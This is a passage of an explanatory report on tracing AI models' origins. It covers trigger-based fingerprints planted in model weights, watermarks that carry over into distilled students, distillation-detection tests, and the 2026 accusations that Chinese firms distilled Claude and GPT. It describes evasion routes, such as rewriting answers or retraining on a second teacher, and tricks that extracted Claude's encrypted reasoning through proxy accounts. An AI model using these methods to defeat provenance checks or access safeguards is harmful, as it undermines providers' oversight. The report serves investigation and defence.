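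Marking hundreds of copies separately takes a lot of training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids further training for each copy by using a generator that turns a description of a trigger and its answer into a small set of additional weights.

Mixture-of-experts models need a different approach, because a trigger may miss the sub-networks (experts) that carry the mark, and later fine-tuning can quickly overwrite the experts that the trigger does reach. *PathMark* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to send a trigger through a secret selection of experts. An owner with access to the weights can check the route directly, and an owner without access can check the model's answer to the trigger. Verification was more than 99% accurate on four models.

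### The costs of marking a model

Some marks make the model worse. In tests by Xiong and colleagues, Instructional Fingerprinting lowered Mistral 7B's average score on a set of language tasks from 64% to 49%, and their own method, iSeal, lowered it to 55%. Llama 2 13B lost 11 points with Instructional Fingerprinting and 1 point with iSeal. The French watermark lowered its three models' scores on a French benchmark by one to three points. It had almost no effect on other tests, except that the smallest model lost six points on a programming test.

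The owner also has to keep the mark secret for as long as it might be needed. Inputs that resembled a secret trigger sometimes produced the planted answer, in one case 36% of the time, which makes the trigger easier to discover. An operator who learned that the marked topic was French could refuse all questions in French, but would lose French-speaking customers. Nasery and colleagues advise owners to assume that each trigger becomes public after a single test, which is one reason they plant thousands.

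A mark shows that a suspect model came from the marked copy, but not who made the original. Anyone can download an open model, plant a mark in it and publish the result as their own. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore expect owners to need other evidence, such as training records, computing logs or electricity bills.

A developer cannot mark copies of a public model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the unmarked weights can keep using them, and marking the next release will only help to trace copies of that release.

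## Can tests on a model show that it was trained on another model's answers?

Training a model on another model's answers doesn't copy any weights, so tests on weights can't identify the model that gave the answers. DeepSeek, for example, made six smaller models by training versions of Qwen and Llama on answers from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. A test on weights would correctly trace the six to Qwen and Llama but wouldn't show that they were trained on R1's answers.

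The investigator has to look for the teacher's influence in the student's output or in the probabilities the student assigns to the teacher's text. Both kinds of evidence are harder to interpret than weights, because web training data also contains chatbots' answers and many current models have been trained on one another's output.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

Some providers watermark the text that their models write. Like the French watermark, the mark depends on a secret key and the last few tokens. The software uses these to calculate the number that decides each choice of token, instead of drawing that number at random. The choices still look random, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text follows it. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the model might continue "The weather today was cold and" with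 either "overcast" or "grey". With the same key and preceding words, the calculation favours the same word each time. A student trained on many such answers can pick up a slight preference for that word in that place, along with thousands of other preferences that look arbitrary without the key.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on watermarked text leaves a trace that the owner of the watermark key can detect with high confidence. They call this effect radioactivity. Training on unmarked text is hard to detect in realistic conditions.

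One version of the test requires access to the student's predictions and the answers it trained on. The investigator feeds those answers into the student, records the token to which it assigns the highest probability at each position, and counts how often the watermark key favours that token. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that all three watermarks it tried left clear traces in students made from Qwen2.5-3B. The students also learned as much mathematics as those trained on unmarked answers, so their maths performance would give a distiller no reason to suspect a watermark.

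An owner seldom knows exactly which answers a student trained on. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, get by with the suspect's text answers to new questions:

1. Choose a subject on which the suspect competes with the teacher, such as mathematics, and collect the suspect's answers to a set of questions.
2. Have the teacher answer other questions on the subject, first with the real key and then with many decoy keys that it has never used for customers.
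3. Take a small, unrelated language model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make each collection of answers more probable.
4. Remove the parts of these changes that ordinary models' answers also produce, then measure how closely the suspect's change matches the change for each key.
5. Rank the real key among the decoys to get a p-value, as the permutation test on weights does with its shuffles.

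The p-value is exact because the owner drew the real key at random from the same generator as the decoys. The owner must have fixed the key before testing the suspect model, as with a record of the training order. Otherwise, an accuser could try many keys and present the best one.

The main experiment used 1,200 student models that had learned mathematics from one teacher model. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token, compared with 29% for an earlier text-only test by Sander and colleagues. When the watermark depended on three preceding tokens, the detection rates were 45% and 1.3%. The same run of three tokens seldom repeats, so the student has fewer chances to learn which tokens the key favours after it.

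The trace was still detectable after quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning (further training guided by scores for the model's answers). Further fine-tuning on unmarked text weakened it in the student's answers, but it was still easy to find with access to the weights. The test checks a single key, not a list of candidate teachers. If the student learned from some other model, that key should rank no higher than the decoys on average.

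A mark can also pass to a student less directly. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) puts the watermark in the weights of a mixture-of-experts model, which a hypothetical thief steals and uses to train an ordinary model without experts. The test flagged 79% to 81% of texts from two such students, but about 1.4% of texts from students of the unmarked models. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scores the student's answers. The scores left a detectable mark in the form of the student's answers and its way of solving problems, and the mark remained detectable after further training.

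Until recently, few owners could have used such tests. According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic promises to include a mark in every Claude model it launches in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, in line with new European rules. The mark is sparser in code and factual text, which leave the model less choice of words, so a student model trained mainly on code may inherit less of it. A complete rewrite removes the mark, so a distiller could evade such tests by rewriting the answers before training on them.

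Outsiders can't yet run the decoy test on models trained on Claude's answers. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that most people can't test even a piece of text for the watermark, because the labs keep their detectors and keys private. The decoy test also requires generating Claude's answers under the decoy keys, which only Anthropic can do, so a court's expert would depend on the accuser's cooperation.

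### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A test for unmarked answers can't use a key, so it needs some other point of comparison. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, use an earlier version of the suspect from before the suspected distillation. The investigator collects answers from each candidate teacher and calculates the loss on them under both versions. The score for each teacher is

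score = loss under the earlier version − loss under the suspect

Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 0.90 under the earlier version and 0.60 under the suspect, and teacher B's have 0.50 and 0.42. The loss fell more for A's answers (0.30 compared with 0.08), so A is more likely to be the teacher. Without the earlier version, the investigator would have picked B, whose answers have a lower loss under the suspect because they are easier to predict.

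Rawat and colleagues trained their own students from four small models and three teachers, and kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. Given four candidates, the method identified the right teacher for all 19. In one experiment, it needed only 32 training examples to do so. Given ten candidates, it also identified R1 as the teacher of DeepSeek's six small models and of s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's answers.

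These successes depended on access to the teacher's written reasoning. When the investigators had only R1's final answers, the method identified R1 for none of the seven. This limitation is serious because many commercial providers now hide the reasoning or show only a summary. Unusual instructions to the teacher also made the method less reliable. When a Llama teacher had answered in a special format, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students, or three when the investigators showed each candidate some of the student's answers to imitate.

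Some candidate will rank first even if the true teacher isn't on the list. Rawat and colleagues therefore accept the top candidate only if it leads the runner-up by more than a threshold on two separate sets of questions. They set the threshold using students whose teachers they knew. When these included other students of the same teacher, the method identified the teacher in 13 of 19 cases, and it named no wrong model when the true teacher was taken off the list. When they included none, as would be the case for an investigator who suspects an unfamiliar model, it named a wrong model in 5 of 19 cases.

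### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. With the November 2024 preview version as the reference, R1 came well ahead of every other candidate on both sets of questions. The release dates fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B in March.

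For DeepSeek-R1, the reference was an older and much smaller DeepSeek model. OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues added a second test, based on o1's tendency to use unusual characters such as typographic bullets. They prepared two versions of o1's answers, one with the original characters and one with plain codes in their place. They then measured how much more the suspect favoured the original version than the reference did. Four students they trained on o1's answers had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Most models with no known link to o1 were near zero, although one of Google's Gemma models reached 0.037. The gap for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.937.

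The gap is 13 times the largest one among o1's known students, which suggests that something besides o1 contributed to it. The choice of reference model is a likely contributor. For GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the gap was 0.32 with a smaller GPT-OSS model as the reference and 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019. An old reference may handle unusual characters badly. One member of the research team works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

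The test is less reliable without a good reference, as the GPT-OSS case study shows. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers, while o1, a more plausible teacher for an OpenAI model, ranked low. Rawat and colleagues explain that o1's hidden reasoning lowers its score, and that R1 and QwQ may themselves have learned from o1. They rightly describe all three case studies as preliminary. The QwQ result is a reasonable lead, but there is very little evidence that GPT-OSS learned from R1 or QwQ.

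### Grammatical habits

An outsider often has neither the suspect model's output probabilities nor an earlier version of the model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method that uses only text answers from the suspect and from the models it may have been trained on. SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags. Qwen3-8B often writes phrases like "let me start" and "let me check", which both become the sequence verb, pronoun, verb.

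The counts for each candidate form a profile, from which SCOUT drops the patterns that all candidates use about equally. It then measures the distance d between the suspect's answer to each question and the candidate's profile. Some profiles are close to everybody's writing, so the score corrects for this:

Z = (average of d − μ over all questions) / σ

Here μ is the average distance from that profile to the other candidates' answers to the same question, and σ is the spread of those distances. SCOUT selects the candidate with the lowest Z, but makes no selection if the runner-up's Z is too close.

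Jang and colleagues compared SCOUT with the reference-based method, partly on 12 public models. Various groups had made these models by training DeepSeek's small R1 students further, mostly with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Reference-based method | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|
| Further-trained models traced to R1, two sets of mathematics questions | 12 and 12 of 12 | 12 and 12 of 12 |
| Further-trained models traced to R1, two sets of conversation questions | 0 and 4 of 12 | 12 and 12 of 12 |
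| New mathematics students matched to their teacher, four candidates | 11 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Wrong model accused after removal of the true teacher | 3 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The same, with a teacher new to the calibration | 10 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| R1 chosen when six other models trained on its answers join the list | 6 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The tests in the first two rows used ten candidates and did not allow SCOUT to abstain, so its ability to reject a wrong list after further training remains untested. Finding no errors among 19 students is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. The reference-based method was given the right earlier version in all these tests. When the investigators mistakenly used a version from after the distillation, the method traced only 3 of the 12 models to R1 on either set of mathematics questions, because both versions had already learned from R1.

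SCOUT can still identify a student's teacher after reinforcement learning, but not after the student is trained on a second teacher's answers. Jang and colleagues trained students further on 800 answers from a different model. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of 36 cases after the first 40 answers, and in all 36 after 200. In a similar experiment with 1,000 answers, they then removed the second teacher from the list of candidates, and SCOUT identified the first one no more often than chance. A distiller could therefore hide the first teacher with a little extra training on a second one's answers. The effect on quality depends on the second teacher. Students lost 10 to 14 percentage points on mathematics tests when it was weaker than the first, and gained about 14 when it was stronger.

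No cleverer analysis of the answers can fully solve this problem. Suppose two training histories are equally likely beforehand, and let TV be the total variation distance between the answers they lead to, which is 0 if the answers follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Jang and colleagues prove that any test based only on answers has an accuracy of at most

(1 + TV) / 2

At a distance of 0.2, even the best possible test is right only 60% of the time. The paper concludes that a developer may have used a teacher model even if a test fails to detect it.

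*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) suggests that a teacher's style can outweigh that of the model the student started from. Its method attributed two students of GPT to the GPT family, although one started from Qwen and the other from Llama. For commercial models whose history is unknown, the method shows only which family they most resemble.

### Training models for comparison

Investigators with enough computing power can train their own control models. In *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, Chen and Du (2026) trained 100 "shadow models" from Llama-3.2-3B, 50 on a teacher's reasoning and 50 independent ones on reference answers from a dataset. For each of 500 questions, they measured how probable the teacher's reasoning was under every shadow model, then calculated a likelihood ratio for whether the suspect looked more like the first group or the second. The suspect's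 score is the sum of the logarithms of these ratios, and its rank among the scores of the 50 independent models gives the p-value.

A single question was a weak way to tell distilled models from independent ones, with an AUC of 0.67, but all the questions together separated the two groups perfectly. The test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent one. Its p-value can't go below 1/51, or about 0.020, however strong the evidence is. To reach 0.001, an investigator would need 999 independent shadow models, which isn't feasible for a model that costs millions of dollars to train.

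Chen and Du tested one teacher at a time, and their independent models had not been trained on any other model's reasoning. A suspect trained on a different reasoning model's output might therefore look more like the distilled group, and the experiment doesn't show how often. Chen and Du also assume that the owner knows which questions the suspect trained on, for example from API logs, and that the suspect's developer used the same training procedure as the investigator. Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training lowered the scores, but the test still flagged those suspects at a threshold of 0.05. Chen and Du did not test the effect of further training.

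*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs the student's weights but only API access to the candidate teachers. It uses the weights to generate artificial pictures that the student classifies with confidence, then picks the teacher whose outputs on those pictures are most similar to the student's. With three or four teachers to choose from, it beat older methods by a wide margin. The basic version always picks one of the candidates, so it will be wrong if the real teacher is not among them, unless the investigator adds a threshold. The method was tested on image classifiers and image generators. It would need a new way to generate inputs before it could work on text, because part of the procedure relies on statistics about the training pictures that many image classifiers store and language models generally lack.

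DistillTrace, from *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026), tests models that handle both images and text. It measures how probable the student's answers are under the teacher, and uses reference models to correct for easy questions and shared training data. Without such a correction, Rawat and colleagues scored students' answers under each of three teachers and identified one teacher reliably, but mostly missed the other two.

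### Deliberate querying or innocent exposure?

A positive result from any of these tests doesn't show how the teacher's answers reached the student. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the customer. If a student carried Claude's mark, its developer might have queried Claude, bought a dataset, or scraped pages where other people had posted Claude's answers. The developer might also have trained on answers from another model that had learned from Claude. SCOUT failed when R1's other students were added to the list, which shows how hard it is to tell a direct teacher from an indirect one.

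How much a model was exposed to another model's answers is a better clue than whether it was exposed at all, but researchers have not calibrated this measure. The reference-based method worked with 32 examples, but those were all the student had trained on since its earlier version. The same 32 answers scattered among trillions of tokens of web text would presumably leave a far weaker trace. Nobody seems to have measured the trace that ordinary web text leaves, so an investigator can't say how strong a trace must be to rule out innocent exposure.

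Two changes to the tests might help. A provider could give each customer a different watermark key, so that the mark would point to the answers one customer received, although that customer might have published them. An owner with API logs could also compare how the suspect model behaves on questions a suspicious account sent and on similar questions the account didn't send. General exposure to the teacher's text should affect both about equally, while training on the account's answers should have more effect on the questions the account sent.

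Nobody has used these methods to identify the known teacher of a model as large as today's leading ones. The largest student in Chang and colleagues' watermark experiments had 8.2 billion parameters, and the largest with a documented teacher in the other language-model tests had 70 billion. Most of the students also had one main teacher, whereas a leading model may learn from several over many stages of training. The closest anyone has come to a test at that scale is with DeepSeek-R1, but only DeepSeek knows whether the result was right.

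## What evidence supports the distillation accusations of 2026?

The company that runs a teacher model logs the requests it receives, and these logs are more direct evidence of distillation than any test on the student. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI relied on their own records when they accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The US government made similar accusations.

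Each accusation depends on three claims: somebody sent the queries (access), a particular company was behind them (identity), and that company trained a particular model on the answers (training). If a reader is 99% sure of access, 90% sure of identity given access, and 60% sure of training given both, the probability that the whole accusation is right is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 53%.

### The accusations in order

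In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so proof that these companies used the accounts would show a breach of its rules even if nobody trained a model on the answers.

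The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In June Anthropic wrote to US senators accusing Alibaba of distillation. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

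In July US officials accused Moonshot of using distillation to build its new model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. OpenAI's Greg Brockman would not confirm the accusation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said that these companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

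Two days later, news agencies reported on Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which gives the most detailed public account so far. It covers seven companies but includes totals for only five. The last column of the table shows each total divided by the number of days.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
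| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | not given | not given | not given |
| SenseTime | not given | not given | not given |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high, perhaps because Anthropic counted an unusually busy two weeks. For Alibaba, the June letter implies about 640,000 exchanges a day, well under half the later average. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but traffic may have grown, or the company may have found more of the accounts.

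OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI noticed the activity on 1 July, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and stopped the operation on 28 July, by which time it involved 15,000 users. That averages four prompts per user over the two busiest days, so few accounts would have stood out on their own. OpenAI could detect the users because they all followed a similar pattern.

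### Who sent the queries?

Logs are strong evidence of access because every request the provider answers passes through its servers. The provider can count and read the requests, and it knows when each one arrived and which network address and account it came from. Investigators who test the finished model have to infer these details from faint statistical traces, and may not be able to recover them at all.

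Identity is harder to establish. Anthropic says the companies used proxy services, which resell access to American models through large numbers of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. The name and address on an account may therefore lead only to the reseller. The table lists the evidence Anthropic described in February.

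| Evidence | What Anthropic reported | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and synchronised traffic | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns at coordinated times | The common operator could be a reseller |
| Network addresses and infrastructure | Anthropic used them to attribute the campaigns | A proxy service can hide its customer's address |
| Details attached to requests (metadata) | They matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to individual DeepSeek researchers | Anthropic does not say what the details were |
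| Timing | MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and nearly half its traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Other eager customers would also switch quickly |
| Prompt patterns | Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts | They suggest a purpose but do not identify a company |
| Partners' reports | In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors | Anthropic does not name the companies or say how they identified the actors |

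The metadata is potentially the best evidence of identity because it points to particular people. A request from a coding tool can include user names, file paths and the names of internal projects, which may identify the sender more reliably than an account name, which can be false. But readers can't judge how strong the match was without knowing what Anthropic matched. The name of an unreleased project would be much stronger evidence than a common surname, which would prove little.

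Anthropic says that Alibaba had two main pools of accounts and moved to the second after losing the first, which contained nearly 5,000. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic had to attribute individual requests rather than whole accounts. The figure of 151 million therefore depends on how Anthropic divided the shared traffic, and it hasn't published its method.

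The September report adds a different kind of evidence. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests sent through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code. If a question that a customer sent to Kimi appears in Claude's logs, somebody between the customer and Claude must have forwarded it. A routing service could have done this instead of Moonshot, but it would have little reason to replace a cheap model with a more expensive one.

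OpenAI published much less about who was responsible. According to Johnson, it attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and gave no technical evidence. The method of attack offers some support for the attribution. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model to decrypt it in another, and Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using a very similar trick against Claude. But Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of the same thing, and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so the method alone doesn't show that Moonshot was responsible.

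A company can also obtain a model's answers without querying it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps and routing services. Claude's logs would contain those people's requests but none from SenseTime for the same answers. An investigator would need the vendors' sales records to link the transcripts to SenseTime.

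### Were the answers used for training?

Providers can't observe training on an accused company's computers, so in February Anthropic relied mainly on the content of the prompts to argue that Claude's outputs had been used for training. Some of DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which can supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Both kinds of prompt are useful for making training data, and few ordinary customers would need them on such a scale. A developer might use some of the same prompts to compare its model with a rival's, but that wouldn't normally take millions of exchanges.

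The September report comes closer to direct evidence, because some of the companies apparently also used Claude for the engineering work. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor training runs. That would have let Anthropic see the code, the commands and perhaps the location of the data. Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges in ten days through a process in which Claude cleaned up reasoning that Zhipu had already collected from it. Xiaomi had Claude turn long conversations into tidier examples. A company that only wanted to use Claude's answers would not need to prepare them this way.

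Even if a company trained a model on Claude's answers, the training run might have been an experiment that never contributed to a released model. Anthropic is most definite about Alibaba, which it says used the transcripts to distil Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It says only that Zhipu "likely" used its outputs in training, and it infers MiniMax's intention from the fact that MiniMax owned a proxy service offering Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones. Anthropic published no log extracts or dates of training runs that would let readers check the statement about Qwen, though it may be well founded.

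Anthropic could strengthen this part of its case by testing the models themselves. The reference-based method of Rawat and colleagues, which compares a suspect model with an earlier version of itself, worked well only when the investigators had the teacher's full reasoning. Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning, which outsiders lack, so it could test any version of Qwen with published weights and publish the result alongside those for models it doesn't suspect.

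### How much did the models gain?

The US agencies said that Chinese companies had trained on American models' answers. They also claimed, according to CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop reports that the agencies based this claim on the scale of the campaigns, but the number of queries doesn't measure how much a model gained from the answers.

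Many of the exchanges may have added little or nothing to a training set. Moonshot forwarded customers' requests partly to answer them, and Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the results. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Zhipu. Most of these were used to clean material that Zhipu had already collected, so one piece of reasoning could account for several exchanges. Another company sent over 12,000 requests only to test which tricks would reveal Claude's reasoning, and the vast majority failed. Exchanges also vary in length, from a one-line answer to a long programming session.

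A small number of good answers can still make a large difference. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it gives no figures. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the benefit could grow during later reinforcement learning, because a model that has learned from a stronger one can solve more problems and so gets more successful solutions to learn from. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February accusation would be trivial next to the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but they could be a substantial part of a later fine-tuning set. The industry group Frontier Model Forum notes that the result also depends on the computing power available to train the student model.

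Estimates of how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3 are uncertain. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the model's success but nowhere near all of it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its preliminary score on a combined index of AI abilities was in line with the trend for Chinese models. That score is reasonable evidence against a sudden leap, but the trend itself may include gains from distillation, since several of the companies whose models form it face the same accusation.

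Mowshowitz also suspected that much of the material came from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Anthropic's September report offers little support for this. It describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at the weaker Opus models and says only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up.

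Only the accused company could measure the gain directly, by training the same model twice, with and without the harvested answers. Outsiders may get a cruder test from Anthropic's new safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in October that early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data. If Claude's answers were as important as the agencies believe, the accused companies' next models should improve more slowly. However, a slowdown could have other causes, such as a shortage of chips, and the companies could replace the lost data with bought transcripts or answers from another provider's model.

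### How have the accused replied?

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. On 24 April, after a White House memo on distillation, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the allegations groundless and an attack on China's AI industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the state-run Global Times). China's Ministry of Commerce called the September claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes.

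Chen and Zhang also quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime. Tian said that distillation is a common technique and that Chinese companies had made progress with lawful data. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, so his first point doesn't answer the accusation. SenseTime was also among the companies that Anthropic accused in September.

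Alibaba had not responded to Global Times when the June article appeared, and it did not immediately respond to Reuters in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Its silence proves nothing, because a company facing possible sanctions may have legal reasons to say little. But a general denial doesn't explain who ran the accounts or what happened to the answers.

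Critics, including Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy for its own use of other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over books it had used for training. This may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it isn't evidence about whether Alibaba queried Claude.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the US could impose sanctions within weeks. EconoTimes' late-October summary of the dispute mentions no sanctions, lawsuits or retractions.

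### Why can outsiders rarely check the logs?

Anthropic's September report describes the methods used in the distillation campaigns and counts the accounts, but it doesn't list the accounts, network addresses or payment details behind the attributions. For a network of fraudulent dating apps, the same report gives domain names, a network address and app identifiers so that others can look for the same operators. OpenAI told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

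Providers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A distiller who learned which detail had exposed one group of accounts would remove it from the next. The logs also contain other people's private data. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded included working passwords and surveillance records, according to Anthropic, and the people who sent those requests did not know that Anthropic would receive them.

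Readers must therefore trust a company with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the accusations in its February post to argue for restricting chip exports to China. This doesn't make the logs false, but an independent examiner would want to see the requests Anthropic left out as well as those it selected, and to know how often its methods identify the wrong company. Anthropic reports "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no error rate.

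The government advisory may not be independent evidence. It lists the models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, but Anthropic had been sharing technical details with the authorities and other AI companies since at least February, so some of the advisory's evidence could come from the same logs.

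Anthropic's claim that Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's may be the easiest for outsiders to check, because Moonshot publishes weights for Kimi models. Customers who saved answers at the time could compare them with new ones generated from those weights, using the tests that detect when an API serves the wrong model. They would need the right version of Kimi and probably many saved answers, since Moonshot may have forwarded only a small share of requests. A mismatch would show that something other than that version had answered, and comparing the saved answers with Claude's could then test whether it was Claude.

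## How is a breach of a model licence established?

When an owner has published a model's weights, proof that somebody's product contains the model is only the start of a complaint, because the licence usually allows that. To establish a breach, the owner has to show that:

1. the deployed model derives from the licensed one;
2. the licence covers that kind of derivative;
3. one of its conditions applied to what the other side did;
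4. the other side did not meet that condition;
5. no separate agreement released them from it.

Tests on a model's weights and outputs help establish only whether it was derived from another model. Showing the rest of a breach depends on the wording of the licence, facts about the accused company's business, and sometimes contracts that outsiders never see.

### What licences ask for

The owner has to identify the exact model the other side started from. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that Alibaba released the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3-billion version under a non-commercial research licence. Evidence that a commercial product descends from a Qwen2.5 model, without showing which one, would therefore not establish a breach.

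| Licence | Who it applies to | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | anyone who redistributes the model | include the licence text and notices |
| Llama 3.2 | anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama or its outputs | start the new model's name with "Llama" |
| Llama 3 | companies with over 700 million monthly users | get a separate licence from Meta |
| Kimi K2.5 | commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in the interface |
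| MiniMax's model licence | anyone who distributes the model, a derivative, or a product that uses either | display "Built with MiniMax AI" |
| Gemma (before Gemma 4) | anyone who passes on the model or a derivative | supply a copy of the terms |

*RankLLM* (2026) lists the 700-million-user rule among the terms of the models it tested. MiniMax also has a naming rule like Meta's, which applies when someone uses MiniMax's materials to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model.

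The conditions apply to different acts. A company that runs a modified Apache-licensed model on its own servers and sells only the outputs may never redistribute the weights, so the duty to include notices may never arise. Kimi's condition covers any use of the model in a large commercial product, including one that runs on the company's own servers.

Other terms restrict what people do with a model. Gemma's terms, for example, restrict sexually explicit uses (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025). According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face have "responsible AI" licences with such restrictions. Proving a breach requires evidence of the use itself, such as a product's output or a customer's account of it. If the model runs on somebody else's computers, its owner has no logs to consult.

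If the terms ban training competing models, the provider has to prove distillation and may also have to show that the new model competes with its own.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In its announcement, the company credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run" but didn't say which model the run started from.

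The next day a developer known as Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a debugging proxy, a program that shows the messages passing between an application and a server. VentureBeat reports that Fynn found this model identifier in it:

accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast

Anysphere makes Cursor, and "kimi-k2p5" plainly means Kimi K2.5, a model by Moonshot. "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, and "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch. Anysphere had blocked this kind of interception for Cursor's previous model, and soon blocked it again.

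An identifier like this is better evidence than a chatbot's own answer about who made it, because somebody at Cursor probably chose the identifier so that the servers would load the right model. But engineers sometimes keep an old identifier after replacing the model it refers to.

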